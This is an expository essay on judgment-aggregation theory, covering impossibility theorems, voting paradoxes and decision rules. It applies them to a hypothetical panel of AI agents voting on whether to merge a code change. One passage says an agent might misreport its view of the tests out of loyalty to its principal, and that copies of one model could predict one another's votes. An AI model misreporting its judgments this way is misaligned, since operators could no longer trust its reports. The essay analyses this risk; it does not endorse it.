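A non-simple agenda has a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, the same property that makes majority voting unsafe. Under an inverse dictatorship, the group adopts the opposite of one agent's judgments. This could not work for the merge panel, because the opposite of B's judgment set, {¬T, S, M}, breaks the merge rule. Monotonicity requires that a proposition the group accepts remain accepted when one more agent comes to accept it.

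An agenda is even-number-negatable if it has a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when one negates an even number of its members. On the merge agenda, negating T and S turns {T, S, ¬M} into the consistent set {¬T, ¬S, ¬M}. The property fails only when "not" and "if and only if" express all the links between the propositions. Suppose three agents judge T, S and the proposition that T and S have the same truth value. The panel can then accept each proposition if and only if an odd number of agents accept it. This rule is anonymous, systematic and always consistent on that agenda, but it is absurd, because the panel accepts a proposition with one vote and rejects it with two. Monotonicity excludes such rules, which is why the second and fourth rows do not require even-number-negatability.

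List sketches a proof of the third row that generalises the argument about winning sets. If p conditionally entails q, any set of agents that is winning for p is also winning for q, so under total blockedness every proposition has the same winning sets. Even-number-negatability ensures that a winning set stays winning when more agents join it. Given a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, such as T, S and ¬M for the merge panel, the overlap of two winning sets is also winning. Completeness then implies that the smallest winning set contains only one agent. The other rows follow because systematicity can replace total blockedness, and monotonicity can replace even-number-negatability.

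Without unanimity preservation, other odd rules become possible. For example, the merge panel could always reject S and M and put only T to a majority vote. This rule satisfies independence and never produces a contradiction. In *Aggregation of evaluations without unanimity*, Filmus (2025) extended Dokow and Holzman's analysis to rules of this kind and formalised the main results in the proof-checking language Lean.

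Restricting the agents to judgments about what must or may be true does not always avoid impossibility either. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, 2026) builds agendas by applying "necessarily" to a single proposition once, twice and so on. It proves that, for certain ring-shaped arrangements of possible worlds, any rule that respects unanimity and treats acceptance and rejection symmetrically must be a dictatorship.

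### Arrow's theorem as a special case

The best-known impossibility theorem concerns preferences. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He proved that such a rule must be a dictatorship if it works for all possible rankings, always ranks x above y when everyone does, and bases the group's ranking of x and y only on how individuals rank those two.

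This becomes judgment aggregation if we treat a ranking as a set of judgments of the form "x is better than y". Such a set is consistent if it fits some ranking. Suppose the merge agents must rank three alternative patches, x, y and z. A ranks them x, y, z; B ranks them y, z, x; and C ranks them z, x, y. Majorities then judge that x is better than y, y better than z, and z better than x. These three judgments form Condorcet's cycle and, like {T, S, ¬M}, are a minimally inconsistent set.

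The ranking agenda is totally blocked. For example, one can get from "x is better than y" to its opposite in three steps. Given y above z, ranking x above y requires ranking x above z. Given y above x, ranking x above z requires ranking y above z. Given z above x, ranking y above z requires ranking y above x. Each step uses a different background judgment, so nobody has to hold all of these views at once.

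The agenda is also even-number-negatable, so the third row of the table applies and only dictatorships remain. Independence becomes Arrow's "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and unanimity preservation becomes his requirement about unanimous preferences. Dietrich and List used this translation to derive Arrow's theorem for strict preferences (rankings without ties). Arrow's original version also allows ties.

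Translating judgments into preferences does not work as well. List and Pettit considered treating each possible judgment set as an option to rank. An agent's vote shows which judgment set it accepts, but not how it would rank the ones it rejects. Depending on the assumptions made about those rankings, a discursive dilemma can occur without a voting cycle, or a cycle without a dilemma. Preferences are therefore better seen as a special case of judgments than the other way round.

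### Quantities as well as yes/no questions

Agents also have to combine estimates, such as costs, probabilities and completion times. Dietrich and List extended the impossibility to such estimates in 2026. In their example, GDP equals output per worker times the number of workers.

| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
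| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Each expert's three figures are consistent with one another, but the medians are not. The averages are inconsistent too, because their product, 103 × 30 = 3,090, is about 74 billion euros more than the average GDP estimate.

The theorem covers any "non-simple" problem, now in a broader sense. A problem is non-simple if some assignment of values to three or more issues is impossible but becomes possible when any one issue is dropped. The three medians are such an assignment, since any two of them could be right together. For these problems, no rule satisfies all six of the theorem's conditions.

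Four of the six are familiar. Universality is universal domain under another name. Collective rationality and anonymity are as before, and issuewise independence requires the group's value for an issue to depend only on the members' values for that issue. The other two are new:

- Pairwise neutrality concerns a group that splits into two camps, one of which reports J while the other reports J′. If the group adopts J, then it must adopt J′ when the two camps swap reports.
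- Reinforcement monotonicity says that the group's answer must not change when a member switches to it. In symbols, if Jᵢ′ = F(J₁, …, Jₙ), then replacing Jᵢ with Jᵢ′ leaves the result as it was.

On the merge agenda, the theorem follows from the earlier argument about vetoes. If J is the group's judgment set for any profile and the agents switch to J one by one, reinforcement monotonicity keeps the result at J. The group therefore adopts J when all the agents hold it, and pairwise neutrality extends this to every other judgment set. Since the rule preserves unanimity, it must give some set of agents a veto, and anonymity then gives one to every agent. If A rejects T, S and M while B and C accept them all, A prevails. But if the two camps swap judgments, A loses, which violates pairwise neutrality.

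Familiar rules for aggregating quantities violate different conditions. Taking the median violates only collective rationality. Averaging violates both collective rationality and reinforcement monotonicity. If half the agents estimate 10 and half estimate 20, the average is 15, but when an agent moves from 10 to the group's estimate of 15, the average rises. Adopting the complete set of estimates that the most agents submit avoids inconsistency but violates independence.

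### Why independence is hard to give up

Dietrich and List's second theorem gives a reason to keep independence, which may look like the easiest of the six conditions to drop. They ask why a group estimating GDP should ignore its members' views on productivity and employment. The theorem shows that if a rule satisfies universality and no agent can ever gain by misreporting, the rule must satisfy both issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity.

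An agent can gain by manipulating the group's answer on an issue if that answer differs from the agent's own when the agent reports sincerely, and a false report would move the answer towards the agent's own. The false report may concern a different issue.

For yes/no questions, any rule that violates independence can be manipulated. If a rule violates independence on M, there are two profiles where each agent judges M the same way in both, but the group's verdict on M differs. If we change the first profile into the second by replacing one agent's judgment set at a time, some replacement must flip the verdict, even though that agent's judgment on M stays the same. The agent therefore agrees with the verdict that one of its two sets produces and disagrees with the other verdict. If its sincere set produces the verdict it disagrees with, it can get the verdict it agrees with by reporting the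 other set.

Monotonicity is necessary for a similar reason. If an extra vote for M can cause the panel to reject M, an agent that opposes M may gain by voting for it. List notes that the two conditions together are sufficient for yes/no questions. Quantities require slightly stronger versions of monotonicity, which the median satisfies and the average does not. With averaging, an agent that thinks the others' estimates are too low can raise the result by overstating its own.

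Dietrich and List's third theorem combines the first two. For a non-simple problem, any rule that satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality will sometimes give some member an opportunity to manipulate the result by misreporting.

Dietrich and List point out that members who have an opportunity to manipulate the outcome may not take it, because they may know too little about one another's judgments or may care about being truthful as well as about the outcome. Copies of one model could be unusually good at predicting one another's votes, which would remove the first obstacle. Alignment in the narrow sense used here does not remove the motive to misreport, since it covers an agent's judgments but not its reports. An agent that believes a merge would harm its principal might misreport its view of the tests out of loyalty.

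### What giving up each condition would mean for AI agents

A designer can give up universal domain by assuming that the troublesome profiles will not occur. This may be easier with software than with judges, because a designer can deploy similar models or have the agents talk until their views converge. The agents need not agree completely. List and Pettit describe a pattern in which the members can be lined up so that, for each proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority's judgments then match those of the middle member, so they are consistent. A, B and C cannot be lined up this way. B alone rejects S, C alone rejects T, and A alone accepts M, so each of the three would have to stand at an end of the line. Even if the agents fit the pattern for one change, they may not fit it for the next, and agents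 that converge may converge on an error.

Anonymity protects people's claim to an equal say, and software agents may have no such claim. If all the agents serve one principal, letting the most reliable agent decide is not unfair to that principal, but the principal loses whatever the other agents would have added. If the agents serve different principals, giving one agent control gives its principal control over the other principals. But under anonymity, a principal who can enter ten copies of an agent gets ten votes. List and Pettit also suggest a milder departure from anonymity, in which one member has authority only when the group would otherwise contradict itself, and the others can appeal.

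Without neutrality, a panel can treat acceptance and rejection differently, as the veto rule does. That could suit actions that are hard to undo. But a single mistaken agent can then block anything, and the chance that at least one is mistaken grows with the size of the panel. If three agents each judge each condition correctly 90% of the time, independently, and a change meets both conditions for merging, all three will accept both conditions only 53% of the time. Dropping pairwise neutrality for quantities has a similar effect. For example, if a group always adopted the lowest estimate of how much an agent may safely spend, the most cautious agent would set the limit.

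Giving up independence lets the agents' views on T and S influence the verdict on M, which is how most practical remedies work. This carries the risk of misreporting and does not always remove the impossibility. List reports that Mongin required independence only for the basic propositions, those without logical connectives, and still found agendas on which also requiring unanimity preservation leaves only dictatorships.

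Collective rationality requires both completeness and consistency. A panel that gives up completeness can leave questions open. That is tolerable if someone else can settle them, but otherwise an agent may be left waiting for instructions. The panel may also gain little in exchange. List explains that if it must still accept everything that follows from what it accepts, the theorems in the table have counterparts that allow only "oligarchies", in which the group accepts exactly what a fixed set of members unanimously accept. If the merge panel gave up consistency, it could record T, S and ¬M. A program that reads the first two entries would merge the change, and one that reads the third would block it.

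Keeping the remaining conditions has smaller drawbacks. Without unanimity preservation, a panel could refuse a merge that every agent supports. Without monotonicity, gaining another agent's support could defeat a proposal. Without reinforcement monotonicity, an agent can change the group's estimate by adopting it, so when a panel revises its estimates over several rounds, the group's estimate may shift as members adopt it.

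### A similar theorem for machine-learning ensembles

Machine-learning systems often combine several models into an "ensemble", for instance by averaging the scores that the models give to each possible label. Kedziora (2024), in *Prediction Instability in Machine Learning Ensembles*, proved an Arrow-style theorem about such systems. It assumes at least three labels, models flexible enough to rank the labels in any order, and a method of combining them that does not let one model always decide. The ensemble must then violate at least one of three conditions:

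- If every model scores one label above another, the ensemble prefers that label of the two.
- The ensemble does not reverse its choice between two labels unless at least one model reverses its own.
- Adding or removing labels that the ensemble would not choose does not affect its choice.

In Kedziora's example, three decision trees score three classes, and the ensemble picks the class with the highest average score. For one input, class 1 averages 0.4000 and class 2 averages 0.3967. For a second input, the first tree's score for class 2 rises from 0.34 to 0.36. This lifts the class 2 average to 0.4033, and the ensemble switches to class 2 even though no tree has changed its ranking of the classes.

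The theorem shares its structure with Arrow's. The ban on unexplained reversals generalises the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the condition about adding and removing labels is equivalent to requiring the ensemble's pairwise choices to be transitive. The condition on flexible models resembles universal domain. Restricting what the models can learn can remove the problem, and so can making them agree. For example, with unlimited training data, models that all learn the true order of the labels can satisfy every condition.

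But the ensemble answers one question with several possible labels, rather than several logically linked questions. Average scores always produce a coherent ranking, so the ensemble never contradicts itself as the merge panel does. The switch in the example may even be reasonable, since the scores show how strongly each tree favours a class, and those strengths changed. Kedziora's result therefore supports the general point that combining models involves trade-offs, but it does not show that an ensemble will reach inconsistent judgments.

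### Are the theorems only about contrived profiles?

List and Pettit raise the worry that the discursive dilemma is "just a contrived" artefact that depends on a carefully chosen set of votes, or profile. The proofs do use chosen profiles, because each theorem is a claim that every rule of a certain kind fails on at least one profile. Proving this requires exhibiting such a profile, whether or not anyone would ever encounter it.

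The theorems thus establish that failure is possible, but not how often it happens. With three agents, majority voting on the merge agenda fails on six of the 64 profiles. If those six could never occur, majority voting would satisfy every other condition in List and Pettit's theorem. How much they matter depends on how the agents vote, which an impossibility theorem can't determine.

The objection is more serious for someone who cites the theorems as evidence that panels of agents are unreliable. The theorems don't distinguish a rule that fails once in a million decisions from one that fails every other time, a difference that would matter to any operator. But they do show that a failure can't be fixed by keeping all the conditions and looking for a cleverer rule.

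The theorems also do not depend on the agents being unrealistically consistent. List and Pettit concede that real people seldom have complete and consistent judgments on everything, but note that this strengthens their result. A rule that must also handle inconsistent members still has to handle consistent ones, so it fails on the same profiles.

Rare profiles also matter more when someone is looking for them. A person who wants the merge panel to approve a change could submit many versions until one splits the agents as A, B and C are split, then cite whichever of the panel's rulings is more convenient.

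## Collective decisions that no member endorses

In the impossibility theorems, a group fails if its judgments are inconsistent. But a group with consistent judgments can still make a decision that all its members oppose.

Suppose the maintainer adds a third condition, that the change is reversible (R). Merging is now right if and only if T, S and R all hold. A, which used to favour merging, doubts that the change is reversible. B and C think it is reversible but keep their earlier doubts.

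| | T: tests adequate | S: within scope | R: reversible | M: merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Agent B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (2 to 1) | yes (2 to 1) | yes (2 to 1) | no (3 to 0) |

If the panel votes on all four questions, it contradicts itself as before. If it instead follows the premise-based rule, it votes only on the conditions and derives the decision from the results. Its judgment set is then {T, S, R, M}, which is complete and consistent, but the panel merges a change that every agent would have refused.

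*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring, 2005) describes the same pattern in a court that may award damages only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and caused the harm. The court's award would violate the Pareto principle, a standard assumption in economics, which requires a group to choose x over y whenever all its members prefer x. Nehring finds this more troubling than the discursive dilemma. A group that takes reasons seriously can sometimes defend overruling a majority, but overruling everyone is much harder to defend.

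With K conditions, the panel can avoid the problem in this example by accepting each condition only when more than 1 − 1/K of the agents accept it. If all K conditions pass, fewer than 1/K of the agents reject each one, so at least one agent must accept them all and favour merging. But a panel of three with three conditions would need unanimity on each, and with ten conditions any panel would need majorities above 90%.

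Other merge rules have no such fix. Suppose a change must pass three of four checks. Agent A passes it on checks 1 and 2, B on 2 and 3, and C on 1 and 3. Each agent counts only two passes and votes against merging, but majorities pass the change on checks 1, 2 and 3, so the panel merges it. Nehring proved that changing the voting threshold cannot fix this when there are four or more checks and the rule requires more than one but not all of them. In these cases, any method that votes on each check separately will overrule a unanimous panel on some profile, unless one agent decides everything. The proof assumes monotonicity and unanimity preservation on each check.

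If each vote on T, S and R is an independent coin toss, only six of the 512 possible profiles (1.2%) produce the pattern in the table. The pattern is more common with longer checklists. In the earlier example with ten conditions and three agents that are each right 90% of the time, there is about a 13% chance that majorities clear every condition while all three agents wrongly vote against merging.

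### Related voting paradoxes

The table above, without its last column, is an example of the "paradox of multiple elections", in which few or no voters chose the winning combination of results. Majorities accept T, S and R, but no agent accepts all three. In *The paradox of multiple elections*, Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) showed that the winning combination can even receive the fewest votes. An early version of their paper includes an extreme case with 11 voters, which the next table restates as votes on four proposals.

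| Votes on proposals 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Number of voters |
|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes, no | 2 |
| yes, yes, no, yes | 2 |
| yes, no, yes, yes | 2 |
| no, yes, yes, yes | 2 |
| no, no, no, no | 3 |

Every proposal passes by 6 votes to 5. Nobody voted for all four, and the most common ballot opposed them all.

If everyone votes on every question, the winning combination can receive the fewest votes only when there are at least three questions. If two proposals both pass, adding the two majorities shows that more voters said yes to both than no to both, so the winning combination cannot come last. It can still be unpopular, as in 1993, when the US House of Representatives approved both a budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement although only 18% of its members voted for both.

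The 1990 California ballot with the environmental measures had 28 propositions. *The paradox of multiple elections* reports that none of 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County was on the winning side of all 28. This is less surprising than it sounds, because 28 yes/no questions allow more than 268 million combinations of answers. It is also harmless if the propositions are unrelated.

Ostrogorski's paradox concerns the choice between voting on issues and voting for a party. It is named after Moisey Ostrogorski, a political scientist who criticised party-based representation in 1902. In Grandi's example, each voter supports the party they agree with on most issues.

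| | Economy | Social policy | Foreign affairs | Party supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Mountain | Plain | Plain | Plain |
| Voter 2 | Plain | Plain | Mountain | Plain |
| Voter 3 | Mountain | Plain | Mountain | Mountain |
| Majority | Mountain | Plain | Mountain | Plain |

The Plain Party wins the election, although most voters side with the Mountain Party on two of the three issues.

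The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a related problem in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). Most voters can lose on most issues, even though the majority wins every vote. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) gives an example with five voters.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues lost |
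|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Voter 2 | no | yes | no | 2 |
| Voter 3 | no | no | yes | 2 |
| Voter 4 | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Voter 5 | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | |

If someone proposed replacing these results with their exact opposite, voters 1, 2 and 3 would agree, and the opposite package would win. An opponent could also look for some other package that beats the majority's, but with many issues that search can be very hard. Baharav and colleagues proved that even determining whether any package survives every such challenge is co-NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in all cases. They see some reassurance in this for a group that fears a challenge, but an opponent can propose the exact opposite without any search.

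Anscombe's paradox occurs when more than half the voters lose on more than half the issues, so more than a quarter of all the votes must be on the losing side. It therefore cannot occur if the average majority is at least three quarters, a result that Baharav and colleagues credit to Wagner. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a proof by Laffond and Lainé that the paradox also cannot occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41% of the issues.

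Neither safeguard protects the merge panel. Suppose ten agents vote on ten conditions, and each doubts a different one. Every condition passes by 9 votes to 1, any two agents disagree on only two conditions, and each agent is in the majority on nine of the ten votes. All ten agents still oppose the merge because each doubts one condition.

Grandi shows that these paradoxes share a structure with the discursive dilemma. In each of them, a rule links three or more questions, and every member's answers satisfy the rule but the majority results do not. In Ostrogorski's paradox, the rule is that people support the party they agree with on most issues. Someone who sides with the Mountain Party on the economy and foreign affairs but supports the Plain Party breaks that rule. Any two of those three positions are compatible, so the three form a minimally inconsistent set, like {T, S, ¬M}. Anscombe's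 five voters fit the same pattern if we add a column for whether each voter supports the whole package. In the paradox of multiple elections, the rule might be a budget that covers any two of three projects but not all three. All three projects can then win majorities even though each voter stays within the budget.

Pigozzi (2005) points out in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making* that the discursive dilemma produces a logical inconsistency, whereas in Ostrogorski's paradox the outcome depends on the level at which the group counts votes.

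### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Agents may also agree on a decision because their disagreements about values and facts cancel out. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. One group of citizens wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to destroy it. The other group values the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Both groups want the bridge, but their predictions cannot both be right. Mongin calls such agreement "spurious unanimity" and argues that it gives an outside funder no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse.

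This can also happen to agents with different principals. Suppose A and B act for two teams, and a change will either retire an old interface or entrench it. A's team wants the interface gone, but B's team depends on it. Both teams value the status quo at 0, on comparable scales.

| | Chance that merging retires it | Value if retired | Value if entrenched | Expected value of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
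| Agent A | 90% | +10 | −12 | +7.8 |
| Agent B | 10% | −12 | +10 | +7.8 |
| Average of beliefs and values | 50% | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Both agents want to merge. A group that averages their beliefs and their values, and then calculates the expected value of merging, refuses.

A different formula would not remove the difficulty. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, considered groups that form a joint belief from members' beliefs alone and joint values from members' values alone. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and to respect the Pareto principle. To meet these requirements, the group must always adopt the beliefs of one fixed member. Even that is not always enough, because if the group in the example adopted A's beliefs but still averaged the values, merging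 would still score −1.

In 1995, Mongin published a theorem about group preferences. It assumes that the group and its members all maximise expected value, and that the members differ sufficiently in both beliefs and values. If the group must prefer whatever all its members strictly prefer (the Pareto principle), it must adopt one member's beliefs or one member's values. Under the same assumptions, no group can satisfy a stronger version of the principle that also covers cases where some or all members are indifferent.

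The proof applies the Pareto principle to at least one case of genuine agreement and one of spurious agreement. Mongin therefore considers a weaker principle, under which unanimity binds the group only if the members agree on the relevant beliefs and values as well as on the decision. This avoids the impossibility and allows non-dictatorial rules. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) also traces impossibility results for agents with imprecise beliefs to disagreements that cancel out. But it proves that a counterpart of the Pareto principle can conflict with respecting members' tastes even when all members hold the same range of probabilities.

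Agents that share one principal's values can avoid the conflict by averaging their beliefs linearly. Let pᵢ(s) be agent i's probability for outcome s, let u(s) be the value of that outcome to the principal compared with not merging, and let the weights wᵢ be positive and add up to 1. Then

Σₛ [Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(s)] u(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ [Σₛ pᵢ(s) u(s)].

The left side is the expected value of merging according to the averaged beliefs, and the right side is the average of the agents' own expected values. So if every agent expects merging to do good, the group does too. The same is true when the agents share all their beliefs and average only their values. When the agents differ in both, the group's calculation also multiplies A's probabilities by B's values and B's probabilities by A's values. Those products represent neither agent's view and can outweigh everything the agents agree on.

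The protection also depends on averaging the probabilities of whole outcomes. In an example from Nehring, two investors consider a project that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise. One investor gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Each puts the chance of success at 9%, just too low to invest. Averaging each event separately gives 50% and 50%, so the chance of success rises to 25% and the group invests. If the group instead averages the two estimates of success, the chance stays at 9% and it doesn't invest.

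But then the group's beliefs about the two events no longer explain its decision. It gives each event a 50% chance but gives both occurring together a 9% chance, as if one event made the other less likely, which neither investor believes. Nehring objects that such a group's decisions no longer follow from its reasons.

On some problems, any method that treats the agents alike and combines their probabilities one check at a time will overrule a unanimous panel in some cases. Suppose merging a change is right exactly when it passes both checks in at least one of three pairs, and the agents regard all six checks as independent. In the first case, each of three agents gives 90% to both checks in a different pair and 10% to the other four checks, so all three put the chance that merging is right at about 81%. In the second case, the same numbers are rearranged so that each agent's two high probabilities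 fall in different pairs, which lowers every agent's estimate to about 18%. Each check has one estimate of 90% and two of 10% in both cases, so the group must reach the same decision in both. If the threshold for merging is 50%, all three agents favor merging in the first case and oppose it in the second, so the group overrules them in one of the two.

### When each specialist judges one condition

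Averaging requires every agent to have a view on the whole question. A coordinator may instead ask one agent about the tests, another about scope and a third about reversibility, and merge if all three say yes. None of them has judged the merge as a whole, so it can go ahead without any agent endorsing or opposing it.

Suppose each specialist says yes when it is 80% confident that its condition holds. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. With a fourth condition, the probability falls to 41%. The coordinator can't detect this if it receives only a "yes" from each specialist. To be 80% confident in the merge as a whole, it would need about 93% confidence on each of three conditions, or 95% on each of four.

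Probabilities would be more useful to the coordinator than yes/no answers, but it still could not calculate from them alone how likely all the conditions are to hold. If three conditions each hold with probability 80%, the probability that all three hold can be as high as 80%, if they always fail together, or as low as 40%, if no two ever fail together. Specialists that each look at only one condition may not know which figure is closer to the truth.

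Agents may also have doubts that nobody asks about. Nehring takes an example from Dietrich and List in which two agents each decide one of two conditions. In the case of merging, the testing agent accepts T but doubts S, while the scope agent accepts S but doubts T. Both would refuse to merge, but the coordinator asks each one only about its own speciality, so it merges. Nehring proved that this can happen whenever two conditions have no judges in common, provided that both conditions matter to the decision and meeting another condition never counts against merging. Letting all the agents vote on everything but giving specialists extra weight can cause the same problem.

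Such decisions are often sensible. Groups use specialists because they know more about their own conditions, so the testing agent's uninformed doubt about scope should not count for much. But while reading the tests, the testing agent may have noticed that the change alters a payment file that nobody mentioned. A coordinator that asks only whether the tests are adequate will not receive this information.

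### Overruling a unanimous panel

All three agents oppose the merge, each for a reason the other two reject. A thinks the change is irreversible, B objects to the scope, and C objects to the tests. Their unanimity is an obvious case for leaving the code alone, but if the panel refused, it could not give a reason that most of its members accept.

This reply shows that the unanimous verdict lacks a shared justification, but it does not show that merging is right. Merging is right only if all three lone doubters are wrong. Suppose each agent judges each condition correctly with probability r, independently, and each condition had a prior probability of one half. One of the two votes for a condition cancels the vote against it, so the condition holds with probability r. All three conditions hold with probability r³.

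| Reliability of each agent (r) | Chance that merging is right, given all the votes | Chance on one agent's evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 15% |
| 80% | 51% | 13% |
| 90% | 73% | 8% |

If the agents are right 90% of the time, merging will usually be correct even though each agent has good grounds to oppose it. A maintainer who wanted to be 80% sure would still refuse to merge. That threshold would be reasonable here, since one of the disputed questions is whether anyone could undo a mistake.

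Nehring gives a similar defense of overruling the members. If the evidence about each condition is separate, the votes on the merge itself add no information to the votes on the conditions. This no longer holds if the agents have evidence about the merge as a whole. They might all know, for example, that similar changes have often caused outages. Their unanimous opposition would then carry information that the votes on T, S and R leave out.

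Unanimity can also mislead when agents hold different pieces of evidence. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Both draw white. When asked whether the number of white balls drawn is even, each says this is unlikely, because the other person probably drew black. An observer who knows the set-up can infer from the two answers that both drew white, so the number is even. Averaging their probabilities would preserve the mistake. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this kind of agreement "complementary ignorance", a term from Mongin and Pivato.

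The two people would correct themselves if they heard each other's answers. Agents with the same principal should therefore share their evidence before anyone counts their votes or overrules them. If the principal's standards settle each question and the agents still disagree after sharing, this suggests that at least one of them is not judging as the principal would.

Agents with different principals may keep disagreeing. For groups whose members have nothing left to learn from one another, Nehring distinguishes decisions that affect the members' own interests from those they make for someone else. If the two investors are risking their own money and both expect to lose it, a rule that makes them invest is hard to justify. Their disagreement does not prove that either is irrational, and people arguably have a right to make their own mistakes. If they are trustees for a child, their own preferences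 do not have the same authority, and Nehring thinks the group may follow the combined estimate of 25%.

Nehring acknowledges the odd consequence that a sole trustee who put the chance of success at 9% should decline, but two trustees who both put it at 9% should invest, although neither has learned anything. Nehring explains this by treating a group with a shared responsibility as an agent in its own right, with beliefs that need not match those of any member. But the 25% also depends on the averaging formula. The geometric mean of the probabilities gives 30% for each event and 9% for both, so the trustees would decline. It is hard to see why their duty to the child should depend on the choice of formula.

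Agents that serve one principal resemble the trustees, because their agreement matters only as evidence about what is good for the principal. Agents that serve different principals are more like representatives of the investors. If every principal would still refuse the merge after seeing all the evidence, a panel that approved it would overrule the people it is supposed to serve.

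## Decision rules that guarantee consistency, and what each gives up

A panel that must act on votes like those of A, B and C needs a rule, fixed in advance, for settling the conflict between them. Several such rules never produce a contradiction, but each gives up at least one condition of the impossibility theorems. The table applies them to the original merge profile, in which A accepts T, S and M; B accepts only T; and C accepts only S. A dash means the panel makes no ruling.

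| Rule | T | S | M | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | yes | yes | yes | Independence |
| Conclusion-based | – | – | no | Completeness |
| Sequential, T then S | yes | yes | yes | Independence |
| Sequential, T then M | yes | no | no | Independence |
| Sequential, S then M | no | yes | no | Independence |
| Distance-based | tie | tie | tie | Independence |
| Threshold above two thirds | – | – | – | Completeness |
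| Veto for every agent | no | no | no | Neutrality |
| Follow A | yes | yes | yes | Anonymity |
| Follow B | yes | no | no | Anonymity |
| Follow C | no | yes | no | Anonymity |

Only four judgment sets are consistent with the merge rule, and all four appear in the table. For these votes, the choice of decision rule therefore determines which of the four the group adopts.

### Voting on the conditions or on the decision

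Under the premise-based rule, the agents vote on T and S, and the panel works out M from the two results. Both conditions pass, so the panel merges. The ruling on each condition still depends only on the votes on that condition, but the ruling on M no longer depends on how many agents would vote to merge.

The rule guarantees a consistent result only if the group's judgments on the premises cannot contradict one another, as when the premises are logically independent. It guarantees a complete result only if the premises settle every conclusion. T and S meet both requirements. When premises are logically connected, the group's judgments on them can be inconsistent. Grossi and Pigozzi, in *Judgment Aggregation* (2014), report that Dietrich and Mongin identified exactly when a rule that respects independence on the premises and unanimity on the whole agenda must be a dictatorship.

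The premise-based rule is easy to compute when the premises are the basic propositions. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* shows that the work then grows only polynomially with the size of the agenda, since the rule just requires counting the votes on each premise and checking each conclusion against the results.

Under the conclusion-based rule, the agents vote only on M. Two of the three are against merging, so the panel refuses. This takes just as little effort, but the panel has no position on T or S. The developer who wrote the change learns that it failed but not what to fix, and B and C would give different answers if asked. *Democracy and Argument*, by Bovens and Rabinowicz, summarises Pettit's related reason for preferring the premise-based rule, which is that people can contest a decision more easily when the reasons for it are public. Voting only on M also makes it harder to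 notice an agent that ignores one of the conditions or adds one of its own. The rule suits one-off decisions whose reasons nobody will need again.

### Which of the two finds the truth more often

*Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) compares the two rules, assuming the decision has a right answer. Its example is a university department voting on a permanent post for a colleague, which requires both good teaching and good research. In the model, each voter judges each condition correctly with probability r, each condition holds with probability q, and all of these are independent.

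The next table applies their formulas to three agents, with q at 50%. Under the premise-based rule, a decision is right for the right reasons if the majority vote on each condition is right. Under the conclusion-based rule, a majority of the agents must each be right about both conditions.

| Reliability (r) | Right decision: premise-based | Right decision: conclusion-based | For the right reasons: premise-based | For the right reasons: conclusion-based |
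|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71.0% | 73.4% | 42.0% | 29.5% |
| 70% | 80.7% | 80.9% | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| 80% | 90.1% | 89.1% | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 96.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The premise-based rule always does better at reaching the truth for the right reasons. If the same majority is right about both conditions, T and S, then a majority is right about each, but the reverse does not follow.

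The other comparison can go either way. With three agents, the two rules give different decisions only when the votes split as A, B and C's do. Each condition then has two votes for and one against, so it holds with probability r, as in the panel with three conditions, and merging is right with probability r². The premise-based rule merges in these cases and the conclusion-based rule refuses, so the premise-based rule is more reliable exactly when r² is above one half, that is, when r is above about 0.707.

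A lower q raises this threshold. If each condition holds only 30% of the time, the agents must be right about 85% of the time for the premise-based rule to be better, whereas 51% is enough if each holds 70% of the time. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that the conclusion-based rule tends to do better when the group is small, its members are not very competent, and the conditions seldom hold. It benefits from cases where mistaken judgments still lead to the correct vote. For example, when the tests are inadequate but the change is within scope, an agent that gets both points wrong still correctly votes against merging.

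Supporters of public deliberation may object to a decision that is right by luck, because they care about reaching the truth for good reasons. Bovens and Rabinowicz reply that on one philosophical account, knowledge is true belief from a reliable method, and in some settings the conclusion-based rule is the more reliable method. The merge panel's reasons also matter in practice if later decisions will rely on its ruling that the tests are adequate, because that ruling then needs to be correct as well as the merge decision.

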